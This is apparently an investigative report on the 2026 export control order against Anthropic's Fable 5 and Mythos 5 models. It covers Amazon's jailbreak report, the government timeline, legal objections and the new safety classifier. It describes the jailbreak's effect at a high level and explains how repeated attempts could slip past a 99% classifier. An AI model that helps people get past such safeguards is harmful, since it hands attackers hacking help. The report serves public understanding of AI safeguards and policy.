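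She is the only named outsider known to have read the report in full, which makes her an important witness, but she is not neutral. Anthropic gave her the document, although she says the company is not paying her. She has also spent years fighting broad export controls on security tools, and was on the US delegation that renegotiated the rules on "intrusion software" in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports. She sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Axios quoted a source who said that the administration distrusted her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on whether she described the report accurately, and Anthropic's later account agrees with hers on most points.

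Morris similarly told the Journal that the information in the report was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

Kahn notes that the model had to find the vulnerabilities before it could repair them, so an attacker could use the same process to find a way into a system. But he also says the jailbreak did not give access to the ability that had set Mythos apart, which was finding several flaws and chaining them into an attack on its own. Anthropic concedes the general risk, since attackers sometimes build exploits from public bug reports or from the repairs themselves. It argues that defenders gain more than attackers from finding flaws, which is also the US government's long-standing position on disclosing them.

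Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, now at the security startup Corridor, organised an open letter against the controls. SC Media reported that the signatories sent it on Sunday 14 June to Howard Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. An early version had 42 signatures, and by Monday afternoon the letter had about 100, from companies including Nvidia, Google, Adobe, Zoom and Sophos.

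The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good". They said they already used other models for the same work, and that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and Kimi were among those that could reproduce Amazon's findings. They also said Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security people joked about them on launch day.

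The letter is good evidence of what working defenders thought of the order, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the report. They relied on their general experience of these models and on what she and Anthropic had said about the finding. They also claimed that Mythos is not uniquely good at hacking, while Anthropic says it is. If the signatories are right, Anthropic had been overstating the model's danger since April, and the danger of any jailbreak was overstated too. If Anthropic is right, the contents of the report may still have been harmless, but the safeguards were keeping attackers from a capability they couldn't get elsewhere.

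One signatory, Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the software security company Veracode, objected mainly to the procedure. He told Roytburg (*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, 2026) that jailbreaks are a permanent cat-and-mouse game, and that the company is normally told about the flaw and allowed to patch it. "There's nothing open and public about how we are determining this," he said. The complaint applies to Anthropic's tests as well as the government's.

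### The new classifier and CAISI's tests

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier to target the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. (Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which is not what Anthropic wrote.) Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

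Even with a 99% block rate, an attacker could get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic's other defences, which include reviewing past usage for patterns of misuse, are supposed to catch people who keep trying. The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, and Anthropic gives no rate for variations on it.

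Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A user who repeats Amazon's requests may therefore get much the same help. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the original output was harmless. It also means the new classifier is useful mainly if Amazon's method could have unlocked more than the report showed, which the comparison with weaker models does not rule out.

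The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both sets are "extraordinarily strong". Their reported assessment of the old set is more striking, because Amazon had got past those safeguards and the Commerce Department had ordered the restrictions. But the wording is Anthropic's, from a post announcing the end of its dispute with the department, and the post gives no scores or methods. Safeguards can also be strong overall and still have a gap, so the assessment doesn't show how serious this one was.

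Amazon, too, approved of the result. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, chief information security officer Amy Herzog wrote that the company's AI Red Team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections. She judged that the model now offered adversaries no "significant new security capabilities". She did not say whether Amazon thought the earlier version had offered any, and she did not mention the June report.

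Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It has promised to reduce these false alarms but did not say how many more of them the classifier causes. Moussouris had predicted in June that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defence, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she wrote that this had happened. She pointed out that defenders do such coding and debugging every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Attackers can meanwhile use foreign or downloaded models that no American safeguard affects.

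## The export control order of 12 June 2026

Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday 11 June, and the order reached Anthropic late the following afternoon. The hours in between matter for judging his role because the administration says it acted on both Amazon's finding and Anthropic's response to it. Most of the details come from unnamed people on one side or the other.

### Friday, hour by hour

| Eastern Time | Event | Who supplies it |
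|---|---|---|
| "Early Friday" | Officials talk to Anthropic for hours, trying to get it to pull the model | An administration official, to Axios |
| 1 p.m. | The government phones and gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
| Time not given | Lutnick, on Trump's instructions, phones Amodei, says the problem needs a fast solution and tells him a letter is coming | A US official, to Axios in July |
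| 5:21 p.m. | The letter arrives | Anthropic, in its public statement |
| That night | Amodei calls Lutnick back, having realised that the models must go offline; Lutnick says that was the goal | The same US official, to Axios |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios, citing no source |

The official described hours of early talks that morning, but a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came with no earlier communication from the government. Time zones might explain a little of the gap, since 1 p.m. in Washington is 10 a.m. in San Francisco, but an official in Washington would hardly call 1 p.m. early. Neither account cites a record of the calls.

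Even on Anthropic's timeline, the letter came almost three hours after the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m., which left time to talk. Amodei had several calls with senior officials that day. Nolan, citing Politico, reports that in one of them Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. If so, Amodei still had a choice at that point.

Accounts also differ on how quickly Amodei came to the phone. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says the company claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said the company was in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic later said Amodei himself was on the phone within an hour and a quarter. Both figures can be right if colleagues answered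 first. But if Anthropic was counting from the 1 p.m. call, Amodei joined about 15 minutes before the deadline, which might explain some of the irritation in Washington.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the launch date several times and heard no objection. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Fox Business' sources say the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a 2 June executive order, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share frontier models with the government before launch.

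### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks gave the administration's version in his post on X, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in full in *American Government Takes Down Claude*. Sacks writes that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or "de-deploy" the model, and that "Dario refused". He says the government then imposed the control reluctantly and would like to lift it as soon as Anthropic solves the problem. He presents this as what he believes after talking with people inside and outside government, so he may not have heard the exchange himself.

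Unnamed officials gave similar accounts. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" was to blame. Senior White House officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after they had spent hours asking the company to work with them.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. According to the source, officials gave no details in the first call and demanded only that Anthropic pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

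These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Anthropic's side denies refusing a repair but does not claim that the company offered to withdraw the model, and both models stayed online until after the letter came. It is unclear whether officials offered a repair as an alternative, though Herrera and Nolan report that they did. Such an offer would have been hard to take up in 90 minutes, since the repair that eventually satisfied officials took until the end of June. In practice, Amodei could take Fable 5 down or leave it up while his staff worked on a fix.

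It is also unclear what would have counted as a fix. As thezvi points out, Anthropic could probably block one technique quickly, but nobody could promise that no similar technique would ever work. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official, via Axios, as saying that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Fixing the jailbreak would not have met that condition. Either officials disagreed or the demand was broader than Sacks made it sound.

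Anthropic's complaint that it got no details also needs qualifying, because it had reviewed Amazon's report by that evening. The administration's best argument is that Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while both sides looked at the evidence, but instead lost it for 18 days. Anthropic can reply that officials wanted it to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people within 90 minutes and put nothing in writing.

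A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Officials had an interest in blaming the company. But if the source is right, Jassy's warning led to a demand, and the order resulted from Amodei's answer, which Jassy did not control.

### How a ban on foreigners became a shutdown

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for something. They are private, and they take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict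 sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, whereas this one applied to foreigners everywhere. It worked as follows:

1. Anthropic had to obtain a licence before exporting either model. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the transfers it covered: out of the United States, between foreign countries, within a foreign country, and to a "foreign person" inside the United States.
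2. Transfers inside the United States came under the deemed export rule. It applies to releases of controlled technology or source code, and treats each as an export to the country where the recipient most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.
3. The letter treated letting someone use a model over the internet as releasing it, so an ordinary subscriber's question could amount to an export.
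4. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it.

"Foreign person" is narrower than "foreign national", the phrase used in Anthropic's statement and most of the coverage. It excludes lawful permanent residents (green-card holders), so on paper they could have kept using Fable 5 along with citizens.

Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking foreign internet addresses, because that would have missed visa holders living in the United States. Many people also use Claude without logging in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies build the models into internal tools and automated agents, so the customer may be an American firm while the user is a foreign employee. Export controls are much easier to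 apply to physical goods because, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains, officials can trace those goods by serial number.

Transformer argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were available. Lutnick's reply to Amodei, according to a US official, supports this. But the reply came after the talks had failed, so it does not show that officials wanted a full shutdown from the start.

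### What the letter says and leaves out

Reporters who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, says Lutnick did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models.

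Both descriptions fit the legal provisions that Lutnick invoked. One, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Lutnick asserted such a risk, as the provision requires, but gave no facts to support it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before.

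Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The journalists and lawyers who read and described it did not report any mention of Amazon, Jassy or a jailbreak. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, read it before publication and called it "mostly a bunch of legalese" in a post listed as *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* (Bullock, 2026). Anthropic, Sacks and unnamed officials are the sources for the link between the jailbreak and the order. A notice of this kind does not have to explain how the government learned of a risk, so the lack of any reported mention of Amazon is not evidence that its warning was unimportant.

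Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, although the jailbreak concerned Fable 5. In the published accounts, no official explains why. The simplest explanation is that the two share a model, so restricting Fable 5 alone would have left the same technology free to export under another name. Still, the jailbreak revealed nothing new about Mythos 5, whose approved users already had its hacking abilities without Fable 5's safeguards. When Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June, it exempted trusted partners using Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 restricted, which suggests that officials were more worried about the public product.

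### Legal objections

Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". In his view, Lutnick relied on powers that Congress and the regulators never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially not those used only through an online interface.

The main difficulty is that a user of Fable 5 never receives the model, because its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on the provider's servers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had consistently held that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. It said this in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which are still on its website. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would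 be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government could answer that access lets a user copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the argument is unlikely to succeed, because the deemed export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

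In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another legal basis for the order. He notes that the regulations count information necessary to develop or use controlled items as technology, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify restricting dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign access would also require showing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them. On this theory, the order's legality depends partly on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without mentioning particular outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build.

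Another problem is that the military intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, yet Lutnick used it to restrict people from every country, including allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for the risk he cited, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

Bullock also raised the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could escape the controls through a related exemption for software already widely available to the public.

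Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. An export attorney called the government's case "persuasive" in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this view, if officials believed that foreigners could reach dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later.

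On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking what evidence supported the finding of risk, when officials had first contacted the developer, and whether they had given it a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. He compared the order with an ordinary licence application, which other departments review, but this does not answer the members' question about the 2018 act's process for controlling emerging technologies.

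No court has settled whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

### Policy criticism and the administration's reply

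Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", but called it "simply cartoonish" either way. He found it baffling that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would bar the British from using American models. When asked whether the executive had the authority to issue the order, he answered "yeah probably".

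Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models if candour could lead to a ban. The order was also a sharp change in policy for this administration. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had announced that it would drop the Biden administration's export rule for AI, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation.

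Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. But he wanted outside assessments first and protection against arbitrary decisions, and the order came with neither. Politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as a warning about depending on American AI.

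In July Kessler defended the order and said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. That route is officially voluntary, so his remark supports Transformer's complaint that the administration had created a licensing system without passing a law.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about the report that Jassy had raised concerns before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of distributing the model, and that CAISI, rather than BIS, handled such assessments. A US official had also told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. Neither official gave dates or results, and the order came only about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent.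 Kessler's answer does not rule out that officials evaluated the model that day because Jassy had called.

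## Other reported causes of the order

Some officials reportedly wanted export controls on Anthropic before Jassy spoke to anyone, which is consistent with Kessler's denial that the decision was based on a phone call. Anthropic had already quarrelled with the administration over who could use its Mythos models.

### The Glasswing list

Several weeks before the order, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many overseas, that it wanted to let into Project Glasswing. The administration approved the list. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes a passage of the Post's article saying that senior officials began to consider export controls "to claw back the technology" after Anthropic failed for days to name the new recipients. When the names came,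 officials found a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of having ties to China.

WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* identifies the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier and an investor in Anthropic. SK Telecom said there was "no basis" for linking it with China. Its annual report partly supports this, showing only about $1.9 million of revenue from China in 2024 and seven employees there. But SK Telecom once owned about 6.6% of the Hong Kong-listed arm of China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, and still has a small interest in a joint venture with that company. Its parent conglomerate, SK Group, also has extensive business in China. Officials had some reason to ask questions, but none of these reports offers evidence that SK Telecom passed anything to Beijing.

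Both sides agree that Anthropic cut off SK Telecom soon after the government asked, but they disagree about whether the government threatened export controls at the time. The White House told Axios that it had, while people close to Anthropic told Axios and WIRED that it had not. The Post's account fits either version, since officials can consider a measure without mentioning it to the company. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that the administration held off once Anthropic revoked the access.

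Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests that the order may already have been "locked and loaded", with Amazon's finding as the last straw. That looks too strong given Duncan's account, in which officials had considered the measure and put it aside. Gizmodo also points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, whose story moved attention from Amazon's tip to Anthropic's conduct. The Post itself disclosed the connection, and it is a weak reason to doubt the basic facts, since WIRED's sources confirm the dispute over SK Telecom and a source close to Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecoms company.

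### The National Security Agency

Herrera and Nolan also relay the Post's report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This is the best evidence that the idea of an order did not begin with Amazon. They do not say who at the agency was pushing for the controls or whether the controls would have covered Fable 5.

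Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks.

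None of the accounts gives Warner's story as a reason for the order, but such tests would help explain why an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its systems. Officials who had just learned how well Mythos could attack their networks would worry about any weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, even one that had so far produced only simple bugs.

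A White House official told Politico, in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), that officials had run Amazon's findings past the NSA on Friday 12 June and felt they had "proof". If the Post is right, the NSA had already been arguing for controls, so its review was not independent. Its judgement may still have been sound, and few others in government knew the models as well.

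On that Friday, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5 in the shutdown, Defense One reports. Perhaps the agency had wanted narrower controls and did not expect Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone, or perhaps the people pushing for controls were not the people using it.

### Suspected Chinese access

A single unnamed source told Albergotti that the order was partly due to suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not say which organisation was involved. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

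The "China-linked group" was probably SK Telecom, an explanation that appears in the Post's later account and that Gizmodo also favours. Anthropic had deliberately given the company access, so there need not have been a break-in. The spokesperson's denial could also be accurate, because officials had raised SK Telecom in an earlier, separate conversation. If this is right, reporters described the same cause twice, once as suspected Chinese access and once as the Glasswing dispute. There would also be no support for the claim that a Chinese group had used Amazon's jailbreak, because that claim requires evidence about Fable 5 and SK Telecom's access was to Mythos.

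Lutnick's letter does not settle the matter. A person close to Anthropic told WIRED that the letter mentions neither SK Telecom nor China, but Reuters' description of it includes China. Lutnick asserted a future risk, and no account of the letter includes a claim that China already had the model.

### Calls from other companies

Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Three people familiar with the government's thinking also told Politico that Amazon was not the only company to raise concerns. Neither outlet names the other companies or describes what they said, so it is unclear whether they were Anthropic's competitors, customers or both.

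How important Jassy was depends partly on why the other companies called. Companies that had found jailbreaks of their own might have moved the administration to act without him. If they had only heard about Amazon's finding, or if officials asked for their views after Jassy's warning, their calls were partly a result of his. And if Amazon was answering a government request for feedback, as Politico's source said, officials could have asked other companies too, which would explain why six got in touch within about a day.

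The first official explanation points towards Amazon. On the night of the order, an administration official told Axios that Commerce had acted after "another company" claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official mentioned only one company, although the other calls had already taken place. Those calls may have added to the alarm without adding new evidence.

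### Contacts before the launch

In the same Axios article, the official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic "to pause releasing the latest models", and that this failure prompted the letter. The statement has caused some confusion. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* took this to mean that the government had tried to prevent the launch, and the law and security site Lawfare wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to delay the release. If these readings are correct, the administration had opposed Fable 5 from the start, and Amazon's jailbreak merely gave it grounds to act.

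But the official was more likely describing Friday's attempts to get Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already on sale. Politico reported that officials developed "fresh doubts" about the safeguards soon after the release. Anthropic's side says that officials had notice of the launch and did not object, and said in a statement to Axios that the company had explicit approval. In reply, one official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is a different complaint from saying that the government had asked the company to wait.

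A lack of objections is weaker than approval, and the reports do not specify who gave the approval or in what form. The NSA may also have been pressing for controls inside the government while the officials dealing with Anthropic let the launch go ahead. Even so, the administration as a whole did not stop Fable 5 on 9 June, but was demanding its removal three days later. Amazon's finding is the most obvious change between those dates.

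### The Pentagon dispute

David Sacks wrote that people who tied the order to Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon were "wrong", and a White House official told Axios that the two were "completely unrelated". Both had reason to deny a link, because the Pentagon dispute was still in court and admitting that it had influenced the new order would have helped Anthropic argue that the government was punishing it again.

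Some evidence supports them. The White House had led an effort to repair relations after the Pentagon dispute, and Bessent, the official who took Jassy's warning, had worked with Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to restore contact with Anthropic, according to Axios. Jassy had therefore not gone to a known enemy of the company. Officials also said they singled out Anthropic because Mythos's ability was unmatched, a reason unrelated to the Pentagon.

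Yet the older dispute had shaped how officials saw the company. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," one told Axios, and complained that those who had argued for giving it another chance now felt "screwed". Even the White House official who denied a link said that Anthropic had shown the same inability to communicate in both disputes. Herrera and Nolan write that the Pentagon fight helped set the stage. That seems fair, since the fight probably left officials less patient on Friday, but nobody has reported that an official proposed the controls as revenge.

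### Whether Jassy's call caused the order

The claim that Jassy "triggered" the order could mean that his call started the process at that moment, that there would have been no order without the call, or that the call was enough to produce the order whatever else had happened.

There is good evidence that Jassy's call triggered the order. Two administration officials and a senior White House official told Politico that Jassy raised the problem on Thursday, and by Friday morning Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross were meeting about it. Kessler's denial is compatible with this, since the call could have prompted the evaluation he described.

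Without Amazon's finding, an order on 12 June would have been unlikely, because officials had recently considered export controls, dropped the idea and allowed Fable 5 to launch. The finding might still have reached the government without Jassy's personal involvement, because Amazon had a written report and staff who could send it, and other companies were calling too. Jassy could add speed and the attention of a cabinet member. A call from a junior researcher to a technical agency might have led to a slower discussion among specialists.

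A later restriction is easier to imagine without Amazon. The NSA reportedly wanted one, and narrow jailbreaks of Fable 5 were almost certain to turn up. Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler in July described the restrictions as a step towards government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. An administration with that aim might have found another occasion to impose restrictions. This is speculation, and it supports the view that Jassy affected the timing more than it supports the view that he made no difference.

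Jassy's call was almost certainly not enough on its own to cause the order. Officials first demanded that Anthropic take the models down, and several say they would not have issued the order if Anthropic had agreed. Earlier distrust probably also mattered. A person close to the administration told WIRED that the "confluence of events", meaning SK Telecom and then Amazon's finding, convinced the White House it could not trust Anthropic to safeguard its models. The Glasswing dispute had also led officials to consider export controls, which may help explain how Lutnick could send such an unusual letter a day after Jassy's call.

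It is harder to say whether a company on better terms with Washington would have avoided the order. Officials might have given it more than 90 minutes, or accepted its assurance that the jailbreak was minor. But they regarded Mythos as uniquely dangerous and had heard Amodei compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to those of a nuclear bomb. The senior White House official said they were baffled that he would not take the model down over a known flaw. Politico reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it.

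Many officials cite Anthropic's response on Friday as the main cause of the order. One of Politico's sources called the company's "lack of seriousness" the crux of the issue, and officials told The Information and Fox Business much the same. Lawfare also says Anthropic's mistake was dismissing the concerns. These accounts all come from the government's side or depend on it, and they make the order look like Anthropic's own fault.

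The SK Telecom episode is a better test, because Anthropic's side agrees with the outline of events. Officials were alarmed, but Anthropic did what they asked and no order followed. When they were alarmed again in June, Anthropic did not comply, and the order came within hours. Cutting off one telecoms company is a much smaller step than withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. But the comparison suggests that the administration would accept compliance instead of issuing an order, and that Amodei's answer mattered at least as much to the order as Jassy's call.

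Amodei's answer explains much less about why users lost Fable 5. If he had agreed to the government's demand, the model would still have gone offline that Friday, but without an export control. Officials said they made that demand because of what Amazon had found.

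## What Amazon, Anthropic and the government have said publicly

Accounts of Jassy's calls rely almost entirely on anonymous sources. Amazon, Anthropic and the administration have said much less on the record, and apparently none of them has confirmed that Jassy spoke to Bessent.

### Amazon's statement

An Amazon spokesperson answered reporters' questions about the calls in two sentences. Nolan quotes the spokesperson as saying that, for a cloud provider with many public and private customers, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks". The spokesperson added that Amazon does not share the details of these discussions when they occur.

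Amazon had given Fortune this statement by 14 June. It sent GeekWire much the same words the next morning, and Herrera and Nolan were still quoting them on 18 June. By then, Axios had reported as fact that Jassy called Bessent, and Fortune's own reporters had described two separate conversations, but Amazon had not changed its answer.

Amazon's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the call, and did not mention Jassy, Bessent, Anthropic or Fable 5. The first sentence of the statement describes what governments commonly do, and would be true whether or not anyone at Amazon spoke to an official on 11 June. The second describes how Amazon generally treats such discussions.

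Amazon has not denied that Jassy made the call, which makes the story somewhat more likely to be true. Its stated rule covers the details of discussions that have occurred, so it could still have said that he never made the call. It also had good reason to deny a false story, since the press was reporting that its chief executive had set off the shutdown of a product Amazon sold. But many companies refuse to comment either way, because if they denied false stories, people would take their silence about others as confirmation. The agreement between sources close to Amazon and a source close to the White House is much stronger evidence than the lack of a denial.

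The phrase "seek our counsel" fits Politico's version, in which the government asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. It fits less well with Fortune's, in which Jassy brought up the jailbreak himself on a call about something else, although the officials who sent him on to Bessent could loosely be said to have sought his advice. But the statement does not confirm Politico's version, because Amazon did not say that the US government had asked about this model.

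According to Constantin, the spokesperson also pointed to an AWS status update showing that the shutdown had affected Amazon's own cloud. Amazon was among the companies the order hurt, but that has no bearing on whether Amazon prompted the order.

### Jassy's remarks since June

Jassy's first earnings call after the order took place on 30 July, seven weeks after he reportedly spoke to Bessent. In the software company VectorShift's transcript of the call, neither Jassy nor any of the six analysts who asked questions mentions Fable 5, the jailbreak or the order. Jassy mentions Anthropic only favourably, as one of "the two leading AI labs in the world" and a large customer for Amazon's Trainium chips.

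He came closest to the subject while promoting AWS Continuum, a new product that uses frontier models to find and fix flaws in a customer's code. He said more powerful models were making it easier to find vulnerabilities, including many that humans had missed, and called this "obviously concerning for companies that protect important data".

That remark is consistent with Herrera and Nolan's account, in which Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. In July he also spoke about frontier models in general and didn't single out a company. But the remark is weak support for their account, because by then the point was common and he was selling a remedy. Later in the call he said that large companies kept asking about security because of "all the noise and the hype about the security risks" of the latest models. This is an odd way to talk about a danger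 he had reportedly raised with the Treasury Secretary, though he may only have been describing his customers' mood.

The next earnings call was on 29 October. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) focuses on AWS's growth and Jassy's plan to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports his prediction that within two to three years six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads, and that most customers would use several. Jassy isn't known to have discussed the warning in any interview, and he has apparently never given his own account of it in public. He may have said something about June on 29 October, or at a conference or shareholder event, without attracting much notice.

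### How Anthropic described the source

On the night of the order, Anthropic said it had reviewed "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive" and that it understood the government had received one potential jailbreak. It did not say who had written the report or who had sent the potential jailbreak.

Anthropic almost certainly knew that the report was Amazon's. It had given the document to Katie Moussouris before the controls took effect, and by the next day Axios was calling it the Amazon report. Anthropic's statement didn't name Amazon, presumably by choice. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with an investor and supplier, especially while it was calling the order "a misunderstanding" and hoping to get it reversed quickly.

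Anthropic named Amazon eighteen days later, when the government lifted the controls. It wrote that the order "came after" officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. This is the strongest public evidence that the finding was Amazon's, because Anthropic had just spent two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government.

Anthropic became more definite about who wrote the report but less definite about its effect. On 12 June it said it believed the report was the basis of the order. In its 30 June post it said only that the order came after the report, which is not a claim that Amazon caused the order. The later wording may just be a tidier way of telling the story, or Anthropic may have been careful not to blame a partner or speak for officials with whom it had just reached a settlement.

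Anthropic did not mention Jassy in either text. It also did not say how the government "became aware" of the report. The phrase could refer to a call from Jassy, a document sent by a researcher or an answer to an official's request.

Anthropic did not criticize Amazon in the post. It listed Amazon first among the companies helping it draft a common scale for jailbreak severity, and it thanked the "researchers and industry partners" who had worked to bring the models back. Herrera and Nolan had reported on 18 June that Amazon had stepped back from the negotiations between Anthropic and the government. Both accounts can be right if Amazon's researchers helped review the evidence while its executives stayed out of the negotiations.

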